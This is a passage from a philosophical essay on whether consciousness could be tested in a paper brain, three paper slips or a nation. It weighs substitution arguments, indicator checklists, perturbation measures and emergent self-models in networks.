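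Suppose also that the inner workings can vary while the reports stay the same. We can then replace you with a system that also reports seeing a cat, but whose inner workings lead the theory to predict an experience of a dog, or no experience at all. The experimenter infers an experience of a cat both times, so at least one of the theory's predictions conflicts with the inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if we can make such a replacement for every possible report, then either the theory is false or all the experimenter's inferences are wrong. They assume only, roughly, that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything.

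One could avoid the conflict by making the prediction depend on the report. If a theory's only criterion for consciousness is behaving as if conscious, its predictions will always match the judgements of an experimenter who goes by behaviour, so no experiment could count against it. Theories therefore have to be open to refutation without being refuted before any experiment is done.

The two arguments reach different conclusions about functionalist theories. Doerig and colleagues think that global workspace theory is unaffected by their argument, because a feedforward network can also share information widely. Each layer can copy the contents of the workspace to the next layer, where other processes can read them. Hoel (2025) replies in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that we can replace the program as well as the wiring. Anything a computer can calculate has a shortest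 program, even if nobody can identify it. If a theory implies that a system's actual program and the shortest one differ in experience, it conflicts with their reports, which are identical. If a theory never implies such a difference, it depends only on the outputs, and no experiment can refute it.

We can draw different conclusions from the same report depending on what produces it. We ignore a tape recorder that plays the words "I see a cat", and we have reasons to be wary of the same words from a paper brain. This makes these proofs less threatening, because someone can keep a theory by trusting reports from some systems and not from others. But they need a reason for choosing which systems to trust, and that reason can't be the theory they are testing.

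Hoel looks for a solution in continual learning, which would mean examining how a system changes as it responds instead of testing a fixed set of responses. A feedforward network with fixed connections can't always replace a recurrent network whose connections change. The three slips fail this test because their rule stays the same. A paper brain also fails if nobody updates its connection weights, but it passes if its rules change them as the original brain would have. The United States passes too, since it changes its laws and institutions in response to events.

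This may not prevent every substitution. A large enough book could list the right response to every possible series of inputs over a limited period, with each response reflecting what the system would have learned by then. Hoel would need to look at how the book works inside to exclude it. People with severe amnesia are also conscious, although they can hardly learn new facts, so the learning that matters would have to be more basic than learning facts.

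### Working outward from people

If, despite these arguments, we could settle on the best theory of consciousness for humans, we could look for the properties that matter under that theory in a paper system and measure them. We would examine the physical influences between the slips if we used IIT, or the sharing of information if we used workspace theory. This difference is why the two theories disagree about a paper brain with one clerk.

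Human experiments vary only some of the things that differ between us and paper. Researchers can vary how long a picture stays on a screen, how far its signal spreads through the brain, and whether a person is awake. They don't vary what people are made of or slow their brains by a factor of 10¹⁷, and they don't compare people who have conscious parts with people who don't. If every subject is the same in one of these respects, we can't learn from the results whether it matters for consciousness.

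Bayne and colleagues proposed a more cautious strategy in 2024. Researchers begin with several tests on people whose state nobody disputes and see which tests agree. They then apply those tests step by step to less certain cases, such as patients who can't respond, infants and other animals. They keep the tests that continue to agree and revise or drop the others. This lets them correct a test without already knowing which theory is true.

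We could extend the method some way towards the three slips, from mammals to bees and then to the nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. Long before we reached a system with only three parts, though, most of the tests would no longer apply, and agreement among the few that remained would be weak evidence of experience. We couldn't use an ant colony as an intermediate step towards a nation, because nobody has an independent way of checking whether a colony feels anything. The tests would therefore have to jump straight from individuals to groups.

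The steps from a human to a paper brain might be people with more and more artificial parts. But if each part copied what it replaced, the copying alone would make all the tests based on reports agree at every step. That agreement would not be useful evidence, because the tests could not have disagreed.

### Scoring a list of indicators

We can also check a system for many possible signs at once, as Butlin and colleagues (2025) do for AI systems with a list of indicators drawn from theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that this approach assumes computational functionalism. On that assumption, a paper brain that follows the original's workings closely enough would score as well as the person it copies, but that score couldn't persuade someone who rejected the assumption. The three slips might get credit for recurrence but little else, while a nation would get credit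 for sharing information and monitoring itself.

Whether the indicators are independent also matters. Suppose again that you start at 10% and find a sign that is 60% likely if the system has experience and 10% likely if it doesn't, which takes you to 40%. A second, independent sign of the same strength takes you to 80%. But if the second sign always accompanies the first, you should stay at 40%. For example, two neurons that excite each other are recurrent and form a feedback loop, but these should count as one sign because both terms describe the same fact.

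*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes a way to test a system for experience without assuming computational functionalism. It distinguishes five levels at which we can describe a system and collects indicators for each. A user estimates how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness, and a statistical model combines these estimates with the evidence. The table lists some facts about our three cases that would be relevant at each level.

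| Level | Three slips | Paper brain with one clerk | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None beyond the changing marks | That of the person copied, if it has a robot body | Trades, threatens and negotiates |
| Computation | A rule that compares two marks | The brain's, at the level of neurons | No agreed description |
| Physical causes | Each slip affects the others through the clerk | Every influence passes through the clerk | Much denser within people than between them |
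| Living organism | No | No, apart from the clerk | Its members are alive |
| Organism in its surroundings | No | No, though a robot could link it to surroundings | A long history of dealing with them |

Two people could agree on every fact about the paper brain and still differ on how likely it is to be conscious. Suppose, for simplicity, that both are certain it has what the first two levels, behaviour and computation, require and lacks what the other three require. One gives computation a 60% chance of being the level that matters and each of the other four 10%, so she is 70% confident that the paper brain is conscious. The other gives behaviour and computation 10% each and divides the remaining 80% among the other three levels, so he is 20% confident.

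In the proposal's own examples, the model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat, but its figures for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the starting judgments and how one reads the evidence. The human and the thermostat are useful for catching gross errors, but they don't help us decide how to weigh the levels, because a human has what every level requires and a thermostat has almost none of it. The paper brain is a hard case because it has what some levels require and lacks what others require.

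This method is still useful because it shows people whether they disagree about the facts or about which facts matter. Campero and colleagues similarly sort objections to digital consciousness by Marr's distinction between a system's task, the steps it follows and its physical machinery. For example, someone who thinks that brain chemistry matters won't change their mind because a clerk has followed the right steps.

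A simpler test would give a single number. In *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Fagan (2026) proposes dividing the amount of a system's successful output by the amount of information it must store to produce it. The clerk described earlier could produce twenty marks either from a short rule or from a book with more than a million entries. If each entry stores one mark, the book scores less than 0.00002, while a rule that takes six entries to write out scores about 3.3.

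Fagan's measure separates a compact system from a giant list by examining their internal structure, but it isn't clear what this has to do with feeling. A pocket calculator stores a fixed set of rules and can give correct answers for years, so its score rises as long as somebody keeps pressing the keys. Fagan calls the quantity "operational consciousness" but claims only to have captured a difference in structure. A high score for paper would show that its rules were efficient.

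### Disturbing the system

If a patient can't answer, doctors can disturb the brain and measure its response. In a method Casali and colleagues published in 2013, a magnetic pulse sets off activity in the cortex, electrodes record it, and a computer measures how far the record can be compressed. The less it can be compressed, the higher the score. Activity therefore scores high if it spreads widely and develops differently in different areas, and low if it stays in one place or rises and falls everywhere together.

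Doerig and colleagues report that measures of this kind, used as practical substitutes for Φ, are low in coma, intermediate in patients with minimal consciousness and highest when people are awake. They accept that such a measure may work as a consciousness meter for humans, but explain its success differently. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and recurrent connections let it do more with fewer neurons. A waking brain may therefore integrate information because that is efficient, even if consciousness isn't integration.

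We can disturb the three slips by hand. Suppose they are resting at 011 and the clerk changes the first mark to a 1. Under the original rule, 111 becomes 000 and stays there. After one round, the first slip is back to its old mark and the other two have changed permanently. The disturbance has reached every part of the system, but the record contains so few marks that there is little to compress. We couldn't use a threshold set with recordings from human brains to interpret it.

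For a paper brain, the clerk could change the marks that correspond to the neurons the pulse affects and record what followed. If the paper faithfully copied a waking brain, the record would match that brain's, so we would expect the paper to score as awake whether or not it felt anything. We could instead disturb the physical system by jogging the clerk's elbow or swapping two of his pencils, and the result would be very different. To choose the right disturbance, we would already have to know whether the computation or its physical machinery matters for experience.

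A nation is easier to disturb in an informative way. Researchers could give a piece of news to one town and record how people across the country responded over the next month. Much of the complexity in that record would come from what happened inside each person, so they could also give the news to similar people who couldn't talk to one another. The difference between the two records would show how much the interaction added. The result would bear on Chalmers's suggestion that a nation's abilities come mostly from its members, and researchers could run the experiment without settling what consciousness is. A large difference would show that Americans influence one another a great deal, but it wouldn't show that the country feels anything.

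### Connecting the system to a person

Another approach is to connect the system to somebody's brain and ask the person what changes. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the brain areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same nerve impulses as the old tissue did. The patient still says that she hears the rain and enjoys it. According to IIT, the implant contributes no experience of its own, but her report can't test this claim. As in Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons, the operation is designed so that she would say the same thing even if the sound had disappeared.

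Adding a system to a brain, unlike replacing a part, could let the person report something new. Suppose a fast mechanical paper system, connected to a woman's visual cortex, made her see a colour she had never seen before. Her report would not show that the paper had the experience and shared it with her. A camera connected to the same nerves might also make her see something new, and we would say that the camera caused an experience in her brain.

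To show that the paper was doing more than a camera, we would have to establish that her experience depended on the paper's inner workings and not just on the signals it sent. But if we changed those workings and kept the signals the same, her brain would receive the same input and she would give the same report. If we changed the signals as well, a change in her report would be no surprise on either view.

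The slips and the nation are no easier to test in this way. Three slips could control a single electrode, and a person might feel a flicker each time a mark changed. But she might feel the same flicker if a light switch controlled the electrode, so it wouldn't show that the slips are conscious. Americans exchange signals with the rest of their country all day and don't report feeling its experiences, but Cerullo's objection to IIT's exclusion rule suggests that this isn't evidence that the country has none.

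### A report that nobody copied

A system's report of experience would be better evidence if nobody had arranged for the system to give it. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* describes a programme that might produce such a report. It starts with a cellular automaton, a set of cells that are each updated according to their neighbours' states, as slips of paper could be. Small networks would observe parts of this world, predict what happened next and exchange imperfect messages about it. Researchers would check whether the networks developed a shared model that represented the group itself.

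They would measure whether such self-models arise and how these depend on communication. The programme takes computational functionalism as its framework, so finding a self-model wouldn't by itself show that the group felt anything. But if the networks had never received any human language, they couldn't have copied their self-descriptions from ours. If their messages began to distinguish how things were from how they seemed, and then to express puzzlement that no account of the cells captured how things seemed, we couldn't explain this as Block does, by saying that somebody designed the system to talk like us.

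If such messages were 60% likely from a group with experiences and 10% likely from a group without them, they would raise someone's confidence that the group has experiences from 10% to 40%. But the 10% likelihood may be too low, because a system that can't observe most of its own workings might become puzzled about itself without feeling anything. If the messages were 50% likely from a group without experiences, they would raise that confidence only to about 12%. Researchers could estimate this likelihood by building many simple systems with limited access to their own states and counting how many showed this kind of puzzlement, but they would have to assume that those systems felt nothing.
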